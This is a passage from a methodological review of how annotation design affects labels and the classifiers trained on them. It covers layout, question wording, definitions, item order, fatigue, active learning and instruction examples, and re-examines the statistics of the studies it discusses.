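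*Bias in the Loop* had true answers but no unaided annotators for comparison. Schroeder and colleagues included unaided annotators but had no true answers, so neither experiment could measure whether suggestions make labels more or less accurate. Neither team trained a model on the resulting labels. A classifier trained on assisted labels would presumably reproduce some of the suggesting model's tendencies, and those tendencies would raise its score on a test set made with the same suggestions.

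## Experiments that also train classifiers on the labels

Kern and colleagues, who introduced the term "annotation sensitivity", ran the experiment that comes closest to a full test. They randomly assigned annotators to layouts, used the same tweets in every layout, trained a separate classifier on each layout's labels and repeated the training ten times. The experiment lacks only a baseline, because no two groups of annotators used the same layout. Other researchers changed the question or the definition instead of the layout. Some found larger differences between classifiers, though mostly with weaker experimental designs.

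### Five layouts for 3,000 tweets

In late 2022, Kern and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific. They took 3,000 tweets from an older collection of 25,000 and deliberately included many borderline cases. The original annotators had disagreed about almost two thirds of the 3,000. Layout probably affects the labels for these tweets more than it would for a random sample of tweets.

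All annotators read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples, and then labeled up to 50 tweets each. A tweet could be hateful, offensive, both or neither. Three people labeled each tweet in each layout, which produced 44,900 usable judgments on each of the two questions. The last two columns of the table give the balanced accuracy of the classifiers trained on each layout's labels.

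| Layout | Task | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive | Accuracy, hate speech | Accuracy, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels and "neither" on one screen, select all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| B | For each tweet, the hate speech question, then the offensive language question | 29.6% | 58.8% | 0.704 | 0.792 |
| C | For each tweet, the offensive language question, then the hate speech question | 28.2% | 58.5% | 0.681 | 0.802 |
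| D | Hate speech for all 50 tweets, then offensive language for the same 50 | 33.5% | 54.4% | 0.701 | 0.797 |
| E | Offensive language for all 50 tweets, then hate speech for the same 50 | 31.8% | 59.0% | 0.696 | 0.794 |

As survey research predicts, annotators gave the fewest labels of both kinds in layout A, the checklist. The hate speech button came first, so an annotator who ticked it may not have considered "offensive". Kern and colleagues offer a second explanation, distinction bias, in which seeing two categories side by side makes people exaggerate the difference between them. They regret not including a sixth layout with the button order reversed, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

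Distinction bias would also fit the other hate speech results. The share of tweets labeled hateful was lowest when both categories appeared on one screen, higher when they appeared on consecutive screens, and highest when annotators answered one question for all 50 tweets before starting the other. Annotators who judge whether a tweet is offensive at the same time may reserve "hate speech" for the worst tweets.

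In layouts D and E, each question got more "yes" answers when it came first, by 1.7 percentage points for hate speech and 4.6 for offensive language. Boredom is a plausible cause, since annotators had already read every tweet and answered 50 questions by the second round. Beck reports that annotators also became slightly less likely to apply either label as they went along.

### What the classifiers had in common

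Kern and colleagues trained their main classifiers by fine-tuning BERT, which means they continued training the existing model on new examples. BERT is a language model from 2018 that researchers then used widely to detect hate speech. The team used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. The classifiers learned from all three labels per tweet, not just the majority label, and the main test set combined the labels from all five layouts.

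Classifiers trained on labels from the best and worst layouts differed by 2.3 points of balanced accuracy for hate speech and 3.0 points for offensive language. The gaps in ROC-AUC were smaller, at 1.2 and 2.0 points. No classifier could have scored close to 100%, because the annotators in the test set disagreed with each other. If ten of a tweet's 15 annotators call it hateful, even the best possible prediction is wrong for the other five.

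ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy sometimes rank the layouts differently. For hate speech, the classifier trained on layout A had the highest ROC-AUC (0.806) but the second-lowest balanced accuracy. It ordered the tweets at least as well as the other classifiers, so its cut-off was probably too strict for the combined test set. That would be expected because layout A produced the fewest hateful labels, and a developer could fix it by lowering the cut-off. For offensive language, the layout A classifier came last on both measures, so adjusting the cut-off would not have been enough.

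Kern and colleagues tried all 25 combinations of training and test layouts and found that classifiers had no advantage when the two layouts matched. Some layouts produced better training labels than others, and some produced test labels that were easier to predict. For offensive language, the classifier trained on layout A was the weakest across all the test sets.

The researchers also measured how quickly the classifiers improved as they added training data in steps of 1%. For offensive language, the classifiers performed similarly at each step. For hate speech, the classifier trained on layout E needed more data than the others to reach acceptable performance. In layout E, annotators answered the hate speech question in the second round, so tiredness may have made those labels less consistent. But the researchers trained only one model at each step, so the difference could be due to chance.

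A second set of classifiers used an LSTM, an older and weaker kind of neural network. The table of LSTM results contains an error: its balanced accuracy columns exactly repeat BERT's ROC-AUC. The columns labeled as the LSTM's ROC-AUC look more like its balanced accuracy. They run a few points below BERT's balanced accuracy and rank the layouts for hate speech in nearly the same order, with layouts B and D at the top and layout C last. If this guess is right, the small differences between layouts for hate speech reflect something in the labels and not just in BERT. For offensive language, however, layout D produced the weakest LSTM, while layout A produced the weakest BERT model.

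### Why predictions agree more than labels

The classifiers agreed with each other much more than the majority labels did. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared the layouts in pairs. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha between the labels ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 and averaged 0.53. For the classifiers' predictions, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 and averaged 0.79. The difference was smaller for offensive language, where alpha averaged 0.69 for the labels and 0.81 for the predictions.

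Much of the disagreement between majority labels probably comes from chance rather than the layout, because only three people label each tweet. Suppose that 40% of people would call a borderline tweet hateful in layout B. A random panel of three would have a 35% chance of producing a "hateful" majority, and two such panels, both using layout B, would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time.

A classifier learns which words and phrases go with "yes" answers across 6,750 labels, so one panel's odd label on one tweet has little influence. If annotators in layouts B and D give a few erratic labels, but on different tweets, both classifiers can still learn that a certain slur usually means "hateful". This averaging removes random errors but not shared ones.

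The high agreement may also come from weaknesses that the classifiers probably shared, since they all started from the same version of BERT and were trained on the same tweets. Suppose layout D makes annotators more alert to politely worded racism. A classifier trained on layout D's labels would still miss it if it relied mostly on slurs, and its predictions would match those of a classifier trained on layout A. The high agreement would then mean that BERT had learned little about a real difference between the layouts.

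The ten training runs can't replace the missing baseline, because they average out randomness in training but all reuse labels from the same annotators. If the 183 people assigned to layout B were unusually consistent by chance, all ten of its classifiers benefited. An alpha of 0.79 means two hate speech classifiers disagreed about roughly 60 of the 750 test tweets, assuming each flagged between a quarter and a third of them. A difference of two points in balanced accuracy comes entirely from those tweets. Nobody knows how often two classifiers from the same layout would disagree if they were trained on labels from different annotators.

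### Labels from the same annotator

For the labels themselves, researchers can estimate the missing baseline from the correlation between labels from the same annotator. Survey statisticians measure how much information this correlation costs with the design effect:

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of labels per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between labels from the same person. A design effect of 4 means that 9,000 labels carry about as much information as 2,250 independent ones, and a test statistic falls by half.

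Kern and colleagues write that all their tests allow for this clustering, but one of their results is hard to square with that. Layout B produced 29.6% hateful labels and layout C produced 28.2%. Treating all the labels as independent, a simple test of the difference gives

$$z = \frac{0.296 - 0.282}{\sqrt{0.289 \times 0.711 \times \left(\frac{1}{9000} + \frac{1}{8950}\right)}} \approx 2.1$$

The paper reports a t-value of 5.93, but accounting for clustering should have lowered the t-value, not raised it. In the team's earlier experiment with 20 tweets, differences between annotators explained 3% of the variation in labels. If that share ($\rho$) is 0.03 here too, the design effect is 2.4 and the test statistic falls to 1.3. If it is 0.1, the statistic falls to 0.9.

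A paired test could give a higher value, because both layouts covered the same tweets and differences between nasty and harmless tweets would cancel out. If tweets account for a share $\tau$ of the variation in labels, pairing divides the test statistic by $\sqrt{1-\tau}$. Raising the statistic from 2.1 to 5.93 this way would require a $\tau$ of about 0.88, even without any clustering, and any two annotators would then agree about almost every tweet. But the majority labels from layouts B and C had an alpha of only 0.54, which suggests a $\tau$ of around 0.3. With pairing and modest clustering together, the statistic is about 1.4.

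The published figure is probably too high, unless the test compared something other than the percentages in the table. The data don't convincingly show that swapping the order of the two questions about each tweet changes how much hate speech people report.

The larger differences are much more robust. The 4.6-point gap in offensive labels between layouts D and E has a simple test statistic of 6.2 (the paper gives 10.23), and this statistic stays above 2.5 even if annotators account for 10% of the variation. Under the same assumption, the statistics for the gaps of about seven points between layout A and layouts B, C and E stay above 4.

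Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, used the same human labels to calculate how much the percentages varied across the five layouts. The standard deviation was 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. They estimated a design effect of 13 to 15, meaning that the variance was 13 to 15 times what sampling 3,000 tweets would produce alone. This figure includes chance differences between the five groups of annotators as well as the effect of the layouts. But under the assumptions above, chance differences would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.7 to 1.2 points, so most of the spread must come from the layouts.

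### Noise or a different concept

Kern and colleagues suggest two ways to think about these effects. If each tweet has a correct label, a layout that moves people away from it adds label noise. If the labels from different layouts are equally valid, changing the layout changes the concept that the classifier learns, which machine-learning researchers call concept drift. The term usually describes a change over time, such as a slang word turning from a compliment into an insult.

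If a layout makes labels noisier, a classifier trained on them should do worse on every test set, and the labels should be hard for every classifier to predict. If a layout changes the concept being labeled, its classifier should do relatively well on test labels from the same layout, since they measure the same thing. The results for offensive language in layout A look like noise. Its classifier did poorly on every test set, and its test labels were harder than average to predict for classifiers from all layouts.

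When annotators apply different concepts, their labels can look like noise. If a tweet is both hateful and offensive, some annotators using the checklist tick both boxes, as the tutorial tells them to. Others tick only "hate speech", as if "offensive" meant "offensive but not hateful". Each group is consistent, but the classifier is trained on contradictory labels with no information about which rule each annotator followed.

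A simpler possibility, which neither reading quite covers, is that people may have the same concept of hate speech in every layout but apply a lower threshold in some. Even that could matter a great deal to a platform. Annotators gave 25% more hateful labels in layout D than in layout A, and a company that deleted 25% more posts would get complaints. Kern and colleagues report how accurate the classifiers were and how much they agreed, but not how many tweets each one flagged.

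They conclude that none of the five layouts is clearly the best and recommend collecting labels with several. They add that using only one layout to label a test set distorts measurements of a classifier's performance.

### Asking about features or about rules

Changing the question annotators are asked is more likely to change the concept they label than rearranging the buttons is. Suppose a school wants a classifier to enforce its lunch rules, which prohibit meals that are high in sugar, contain a lot of fried food or lack a full serving of fruit and vegetables. The school could ask annotators whether a meal has each of these features and work out the violations itself, or it could show them the rules and ask whether the meal breaks them. Logically, both methods should give the same answer.

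In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues found that annotators asked only about an item's features produce different labels from annotators asked whether the item breaks a rule. They used 2,000 pictures each of meals, outfits and dogs, along with 2,000 online comments, and invented similar rules for each set. One group of annotators answered only the questions about features, and an annotator's yes to any of the three questions about a meal counted as a violation. Another group read the rule, judged whether the item broke it and then marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people labeled each item in each version, and 3,373 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers took part in total.

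In all four collections, the questions about features produced more violations. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for outfits and comments. Balagopalan and colleagues think that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether a rule was broken, because saying that a skirt breaks the dress code could get someone into trouble, while calling it short only describes it.

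Part of the gap may arise because an annotator who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. If annotators mistakenly say yes to each question 5% of the time, 14% of harmless meals will count as violations. But these mistakes can't explain the whole gap, because for 11 of the 12 features, people who had read the rule were also less likely to say that the feature was present. They had just answered the question about the rule, so they may have wanted to stay consistent with that answer. The researchers checked this on a subsample by asking about the features first, and found no significant difference.

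In another check, related to the old puzzle about forbidding and not allowing, they asked some annotators whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated the rule. This made no significant difference either, although the subsample may have been too small to detect a modest one.

Unlike in the tweet experiment, the researchers didn't assign people to versions at random. They released batches of work for one version after another, usually within a day or two for meals, and blocked anyone who had worked on one version from joining another. They argue that the timing doesn't matter because the right answers don't change from day to day. But the people who are online can change, so those who worked on the rule version may have been more lenient to begin with.

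A third group answered the questions about features with a hint about the purpose, such as whether the meals were "healthy and wholesome". For meals and dogs, their answers did not differ significantly from those of the group without the hint. The two groups were recruited separately for nearly the same task, so comparing them comes close to a baseline for differences between batches of workers, which other experiments lack. Those differences were apparently small for meals and dogs, so they are less likely to explain the gaps between features and rules, which were largest in those two collections.

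For the other two collections, outfits and comments, the evidence for individual items is weaker than it looks. The share of annotators who saw a violation differed by an average of about 10 points per item, ignoring direction, but two groups of 20 people answering the same question would often differ by that much by chance. The difference was significant for 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments, which is no more than would be expected by chance at a 5% significance threshold. The wording therefore clearly changed people's view of particular meals, but for comments it shifted the average slightly without a detectable effect on many individual items.

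Balagopalan and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the pictures and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on the comments. They trained one set of models on the feature labels and another on the rule labels, then tested both sets on new items with rule labels. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate in every collection and produced more false positives. The loss in accuracy was as large as that from flipping 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

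For comments, switching ALBERT's training labels from features to rules improved accuracy by 5.5%. Keeping the feature labels but replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT improved accuracy by only 2.1%. Both numbers are somewhat uncertain, because results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and which of the two models was better changed from run to run.

A stricter cut-off for predicting violations would probably have helped the models trained on features more than learning a new concept. Their training labels contained more violations, so they predicted more. A developer with a few hundred rule labels could adjust the cut-off, which would close the gap if both kinds of models rank the items in the same order. The researchers also tested all the models only on rule labels, which favored the models trained on rules.

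Balagopalan and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that a system for enforcing rules should match people's judgments about violations. They advise developers to disclose the exact questions their labelers answered and to test a model on labels that fit its intended use.

### Four definitions of an argument

Definitions can also affect some annotators more than others. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*. Argument mining is the automatic search for arguments in text, and researchers in the field disagree about what an argument is. Some accept any opinionated claim about a topic, while others require evidence. The team adapted guidelines from four earlier projects, numbered from the most permissive (1) to the strictest (4), and applied all of them to the same 600 sentences about cloning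 and the minimum wage.

The 1,013 annotators were American liberals and conservatives in roughly equal numbers, with as many women as men. Each person was randomly assigned one guideline and labeled about ten sentences. Every sentence received 16 labels, one for each combination of guideline, political leaning and gender.

Conservative men marked the most sentences as arguments, and annotators overall marked the fewest under the strictest guideline. Labels differed significantly between liberals and conservatives, and between women and men, under guidelines 2, 3 and 4. Neither difference was significant under guideline 1, which didn't ask whether a sentence supported or opposed anything. The paper concludes that annotators' bias depends on the task definition.

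That conclusion is plausible, but the tests don't quite establish it. A gap can be significant under one guideline and just miss significance under another even if the two gaps are nearly the same size. A direct test would check whether the size of the gap differs between guidelines. The tests also treat each person's ten labels as independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 1.9, which would weaken the results with p-values near 0.01, though probably not the strongest one (p ≤ 0.0001 for politics under guideline 3). Only the guidelines were randomly assigned, so the experiment can't show why conservative men see more arguments.

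Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then trained a BERT classifier on each of the 16 sets of labels, using sentences about one topic for training and sentences about the other for testing. Under guideline 2, the classifier trained on conservative men's labels got an F1 score between 0.72 and 0.79, depending on whose labels it had to predict. The one trained on conservative women's labels got between 0.36 and 0.39. The classifier trained on conservative men's labels even predicted liberal women's labels better (0.72) than the classifier trained on liberal women's own labels did (0.51).

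This is probably because of how F1 is calculated. If 60% of the test sentences are arguments, a classifier that labels every sentence an argument gets an F1 of 0.75 without having learned anything. Conservative men labeled sentences as arguments more often, so their classifier presumably did too, which raised its F1. Each classifier also had only about 300 training sentences, with one label each. The scores are therefore better evidence that the classifiers labeled different numbers of sentences as arguments than that they learned the annotators' political views.

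In a more informative test, the researchers trained BERT on about 17,000 sentences from the original collection, with their original labels, and scored its predictions against all 16 sets of new labels. F1 was between 0.69 and 0.72 against guideline 3, which they had modeled on the collection's own definition. The same predictions scored between 0.58 and 0.60 against guideline 4. Within any one guideline, scores differed by at most 0.04 across the four groups of annotators, so the definition behind the test labels affected F1 about three times as much as who applied it.

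Here the classifier did best on the definition it was trained on, as one would expect if the guidelines describe different concepts. The strictest guideline's score is low partly because it yields fewer arguments, which lowers F1, as before.

### Longer definitions and different ones

Researchers often respond to disagreement among labelers by writing longer guidelines. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) varied the length of definitions separately from their content. They randomly gave 354 Americans short or long definitions of four kinds of media bias and had each person rate six news articles on a six-point scale. For each kind of bias, they used three concepts from the research literature. "Linguistic bias", for example, could mean loaded words, grammar that hides who did something, or demeaning labels for people.

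The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 with the definition about loaded words, 3.40 with the one about grammar and 2.97 with the one about demeaning labels. The length of the definition mattered less. The long versions raised ratings of linguistic bias from 3.24 to 3.50 but had no significant effect on ratings of the other three kinds. For three of the four kinds of bias, changing the concept had its largest effect on articles with middling ratings.

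The paper reports significant effects of the concept for all four kinds of bias, but two of them are doubtful because the analysis accounts for clustering of ratings by article and not by person. Wessel and colleagues argue that individual differences are hard to separate from the effect of a definition, since each person saw only one definition of each kind of bias. But about 59 people saw each definition, which is enough to estimate how much people differ. If one person's six ratings correlate at 0.3, the design effect is 2.5. After correcting for this, the results for linguistic and gender bias would remain significant, but those for political and context bias (at most about 0.2 points on the scale) probably would not.

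Even people with the same definition of linguistic bias barely agreed about individual articles, with an alpha of 0.17. So a definition can change the concept people label but leave nearly all of the noise in their labels. Wessel and colleagues did not train a classifier, but one trained on many such labels might average out the noise and keep the change in concept, which would be the opposite of what seems to have happened with the tweets.

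### Inserting a word or writing a question

In some tasks, annotators never see the labels. In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) studied two such ways to label how one sentence relates to the next when no word spells it out. If a text mentions Caesar's assassination and then new civil wars, the second sentence might describe a result of the first or just add another event. The terms for these relations confuse most people, so researchers ask about them indirectly. In one design, annotators insert a linking phrase such as "consequently" or "in addition". In the other, they turn the sentences into a question and an answer, starting from a phrase like "What is the result of…?" Software then translates both kinds of response into the same set of about 30 relations.

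Annotators labeled about 1,200 pairs of sentences under both designs, with ten annotators each. The two designs produced at least one relation in common for 88% of the pairs, but the full sets of relations matched for only 6%. The linking phrases produced too many "result" labels, and the questions produced too many "detail" labels. In one example, annotators seem to have written "After what…?" when they meant "What happened after…?", which reversed the order of events.

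Pyatkin and colleagues did not randomly assign workers to the designs. They used separate pools of 199 and 43 workers, each selected with a test in its own design, so differences between the pools could account for some of the gap. However, many errors can be traced to one design's requirement that workers insert a linking phrase. English has no common phrase for "the previous sentence was an example of this one", so these workers could hardly ever report that relation. The requirement changed the concept being labeled by nearly removing one of the possible answers.

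They then trained DeBERTa, a 2020 successor to BERT, to predict the relations. Its predictions carried over less well to labels from another task design than to another type of text. Combining labels from different designs helped in some cases. When the model was trained on the full spread of annotators' answers, adding the question-and-answer labels raised its accuracy from 0.29 to 0.41 on news articles labeled by experts and from 0.34 to 0.43 on transcripts of talks. On Wikipedia texts, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.67.

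When the model learned only the most common answer, combining designs barely changed its accuracy on news and talks and lowered it from 0.65 to 0.49 on Wikipedia. Mixing designs seems to help only if the training preserves the disagreement it creates. Some of the gain could also come from having more labels per sentence, regardless of design. Still, this is the most direct support so far for Kern and colleagues' advice to vary the layout.

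### What newer models might change

All of these classifiers are old by 2026 standards. The version of BERT in the tweet experiment has about 110 million parameters and had to learn what "hate speech" means largely from a few thousand labels. A current language model has already learned a detailed concept of hate speech before it is trained on any of those labels.

This could make instrument effects on models smaller or larger. A model with a strong prior idea of the concept may need only a few examples and be little affected by noisy ones. But it may also learn patterns that BERT missed. If layout D does make people more alert to politely worded racism, a more capable model could learn the same sensitivity, and classifiers trained on labels from different layouts would then differ more. The agreement of 0.79 between BERT's hate speech predictions is weak evidence about which of these would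 happen.

Reiter and colleagues had seven more recent language models label the 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, but they did not train classifiers on those labels. In September 2026 they still listed that training as future work.

A first attempt would need no new annotators, because Kern and colleagues have published their labels. Researchers could fine-tune a current model on each layout's labels and count how many tweets it flags. They could also roughly estimate the missing baseline. Each layout has three labels per tweet, so its annotators could be split into groups that each labeled most of the tweets about once. Two models trained on different groups from layout B would show how much predictions vary when only the annotators change. Comparing them with a model trained on a similar group from layout D would show whether changing the layout adds to that variation.

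## Re-analyses of existing annotation records

Many labeling projects publish every label and identify the annotator who gave it, and some also record the order of the items or the time of each click. Researchers can search these records for effects of task design without paying for new labels, and they often have more data than they could afford to collect in a new experiment. But the records can only show the effects of features that happened to vary in the original project, and if two features always varied together, their effects can't be separated however much data there is.

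How an analysis treats repeated labels also matters. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) re-analysed four collections of harmful language, including one in which 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness. An earlier analysis of that collection had found differences between demographic groups. When the re-analysis gave every annotator and every comment their own baseline, no demographic characteristic clearly predicted the ratings by itself. Each person had given about 50 ratings, so a few unusually strict people could easily have looked like a demographic trend.

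### Position in the batch

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck and colleagues used 44,550 labels from the five-layout experiment to test whether a tweet's position in its batch of 50 affected its labels. The team had put the tweets into batches at random and shuffled each batch, so late tweets should have been about as nasty as early ones. They fitted a straight line:

$$P(\text{yes}) = a + b \times \text{position}$$

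Each later position in the sequence lowered the chance of a hate speech label by 0.057 percentage points and of an offensive language label by 0.090. Over the 49 steps from the first tweet to the fiftieth, that adds up to 2.8 points for hate speech and 4.4 for offensive language (the paper gives 4.5). The decline can't continue at that rate for long, since annotators would stop finding any hate speech after about 500 tweets.

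Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom. However, all the annotators who worked on a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so the tweet in position 40 always followed the same 39 tweets. Researchers therefore can't use these records to separate fatigue from practice or from contrast with the preceding tweet. They would need labels for the same tweet placed early and late, and after different tweets.

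The fixed order also weakens the evidence that position matters. Only 60 different tweets appeared in any one position, and if the late ones happened to be slightly milder, all 15 annotators' labels would reflect it. The published standard errors are about the size expected if all 44,550 labels were independent. But the agreement between layouts suggests that differences between tweets account for roughly 30% of the variation in hate speech labels and 40% in offensive language labels. Adjusting for this lowers the test statistic from 3.8 to about 1.7 for hate speech, which chance could explain, and from 5.6 to about 2.2 for offensive language, which is borderline.

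Comparing the layouts helps a little in explaining the decline. All five showed the tweets in the same order, so a few mild tweets near the end would have made labels decline about equally in each. But the decline in offensive labels ranged from 0.14 points per position in layout C to 0.02 in layout D. Simple fatigue doesn't fit well either. Annotators in layouts D and E should have been most tired in the second round of questions. Hate speech labels declined more steeply in E's second round than in any other layout, but offensive language labels declined least in D's second round. With ten slopes to compare, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

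### Fatigue over several weeks

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) examined a project in which three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, between March and May. The students labeled each tweet positive, negative or neutral, or chose one of two other options, which were rarely used. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, as measured by Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance by assuming that every label is equally likely.

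The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9, but the timing doesn't match the fall in agreement. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had leveled off.

Abdulmumin and colleagues cite longer runs of the same label as a sign of "autopilot". The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. But careful annotators produce runs too. If labels with the project's final mix (43% neutral, 42% negative, 15% positive) came in random order, the average run would be 1.6. Someone who called 60% of tweets neutral and 32% negative would average 1.9 without being on autopilot.

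The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last label on a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labeled it within a minute, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think people who work at the same time are in a similar state of mind. However, the time gaps were mostly short in the early batches and averaged over 20 days in the last batch, so this is partly a comparison of early and late work. The later batches also overlapped with tests and the end of the semester.

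The students may also have talked to each other. Three people working separately at slightly different speeds would soon drift more than a minute apart, but these three stayed within a minute of each other for 901 tweets. The software hid their labels from one another but couldn't stop them from talking. If they did talk, agreement may have fallen because the later labels were more independent, and those labels might be no worse than the earlier ones. The project had no independent answer key that could settle this.

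Hidden repeats give clearer evidence of drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, gave two annotators items in random order and secretly showed them 80 items twice. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of the repeats, and the other did so for 67. The second annotator's share of "annoying" labels was steady within each of two batches but rose between them. For items from 2026, it went from 5.6% to 10.0%. Fatigue should change the share gradually within a batch, so the annotator seems more likely to have used a different threshold on a different day. The researchers had also analysed the first batch before the second began, which might have primed the annotator.

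### The previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested directly whether one label depends on the label before it. They used existing labels from crowdworkers and fitted this regression:

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Gold}_t + \eta$$

$Y_{i,t}$ is annotator $i$'s label for the item in position $t$, $\text{Gold}_t$ is an expert's label for the same item, and $\eta$ is random error. If annotators judge each item on its own merits, their previous label does not help predict their current one, and $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive $\beta_1$ suggests assimilation, while a negative one suggests either contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who has just answered "true" several times feels that a "false" is due.

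In two of the tasks, workers chose between two answers. One task asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the other asked which of two events came first. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, $\beta_1$ was -0.17 for the sentence task and -0.57 for the events task. These are changes in log-odds, so if an item had a 50% chance of being labeled "true" after a "false", it would have a 46% chance after a "true" in the sentence task and a 36% chance in the events task. Among all workers, neither effect was significant. The paper's text describes both of these effects as negative, but its table lists a positive 0.198 for the events task. Either sign could be right, since workers who give every item the same answer create positive dependence.

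Ratings of machine translations on a 100-point slider showed assimilation instead. When a reliable worker's previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next score was 0.03 standard deviations higher. For workers whose ratings the project had rejected, it was 0.19 higher. Among reliable workers, the effect shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence batch to 0.015 in the last third. Mathur and colleagues think people were learning to use the scale. Tiredness would more plausibly have made the effect grow.

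The figure of 0.03 is probably too low. This task had no expert scores, so the regression used the average score from at least 15 workers as the true quality of each translation. Those workers all saw the sentences in the same order. If a terrible translation lowers every worker's next score, it also lowers the average, so in the regression the effect looks like lower quality. A simpler comparison found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12.

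Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each worker, so that most of this bias cancels out in the average. They expect the bias to do little harm to rankings of whole translation systems, because each system's outputs appeared at random places in the batches. Scores of individual sentences are more vulnerable to the bias, and developers use such scores to train automatic measures of translation quality. They did not train any models in the study.

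Shuffling items can remove context that annotators need, such as the part of a conversation before someone gets angry. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) tests whether emotion labels are closer to the speakers' own reports when annotators hear audio clips in context rather than in random order.

Annotators occasionally notice the effect themselves. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had people rate 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), with a separate random order for each person. One annotator said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. That would be a contrast effect, although people are often wrong about what influenced them.

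The interview followed a second round of rating, four months after the first, in which two annotators rescored 250 texts. Their new scores correlated with their own old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42, though they agreed with each other much more than before (0.68). But the researchers had picked 220 of these texts because the original scores were far apart. If chance caused part of that disagreement, agreement would rise in a second round even if context had no effect. Anyone who has the original order in which each annotator saw the texts could run Mathur and colleagues' regression on these ratings to check the annotator's hunch.

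### When a model chooses the order

In uncertainty sampling, the most common form of active learning, the classifier selects the items whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5 for labeling, so their order is not random. If football insults get hate-speech predictions near 0.5, the annotator may get twenty of them in a row. The classifier then learns from the annotator's answers before selecting more items, so the order depends on the annotator's earlier labels as well as on the content.

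This lets labeling errors affect which items are labeled next. Suppose the annotator calls five football insults hateful and then, feeling that a "no" is due, calls the sixth harmless. The classifier may become less certain about similar insults and select more of them, or classify them as harmless with high confidence and stop selecting them. Adding annotators doesn't help if they all work through the same list. These errors would also be hard to detect in a later re-analysis, since neighboring items are similar and would tend to get similar labels anyway.

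*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) adds that giving the same label repeatedly makes annotators tired and distracted, so they are more likely to mislabel the first item that needs a different one. Like Beck and colleagues, it suggests presenting items in random order. A developer could have the classifier pick a hundred items at once, then shuffle them separately for each annotator. The batch would still contain unusually many borderline items, but each item would no longer appear next to the same items for every annotator.

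### Examples that annotators copy

Instructions usually include examples, which annotators may treat as templates. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this in 14 datasets for testing language understanding. In most of these projects, annotators wrote questions, so the study shows how examples affect what people write and is only indirect evidence about how examples affect labeling.

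For each dataset, the researchers searched the instructions by hand for the most common word pattern, then counted how often it appeared in the finished data. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples in the instructions and about 61% of what annotators wrote. In Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, questions like "What is the name..." made up 36% of the examples but nearly 60% of the data.

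These percentages don't measure how much people copied, because several of the patterns are as broad as "what" followed by a verb like "is" or "did", which would be common in almost any set of English questions. Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, from instructions with or without examples. For questions about how long events last, 68% used the pattern "how long" when the instructions had examples and 38% when they didn't. For Quoref's pattern, the shares were 32% and 8%. The examples seem to matter, but with ten people the size of the effect is very uncertain. Over half of the "how long" questions might have appeared without the examples, because "how long" is the natural way to ask about a duration.

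The researchers also trained models on seven of the datasets. The clearest result comes from DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers in a text, where the pattern is "how many" followed by a word like "yards" or "touchdowns". A model trained only on questions with this pattern got an F1 of 75.7 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 31.8 on those without it. A model trained on both kinds scored 76.0 and 78.9. The first model therefore did poorly on the other questions because it had not learned to answer them, not because they were harder.

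Real training sets contain questions both with and without the pattern, so the practical effect is smaller. With the full training data, the smaller models, mostly the 220-million-parameter version of Google's T5, averaged 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the others. Parmar and colleagues conclude that test scores overestimate the models' ability, because the test questions share the pattern too. Some of the gap may instead exist because the questions without the pattern are harder.

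They also conclude that larger models are less sensitive to the pattern. This was true of T5, where the gap was 5.2 points for the smaller version and 1.4 for the larger on the six datasets that both were tested on. But for BART, the gap was 4.9 points at both sizes.

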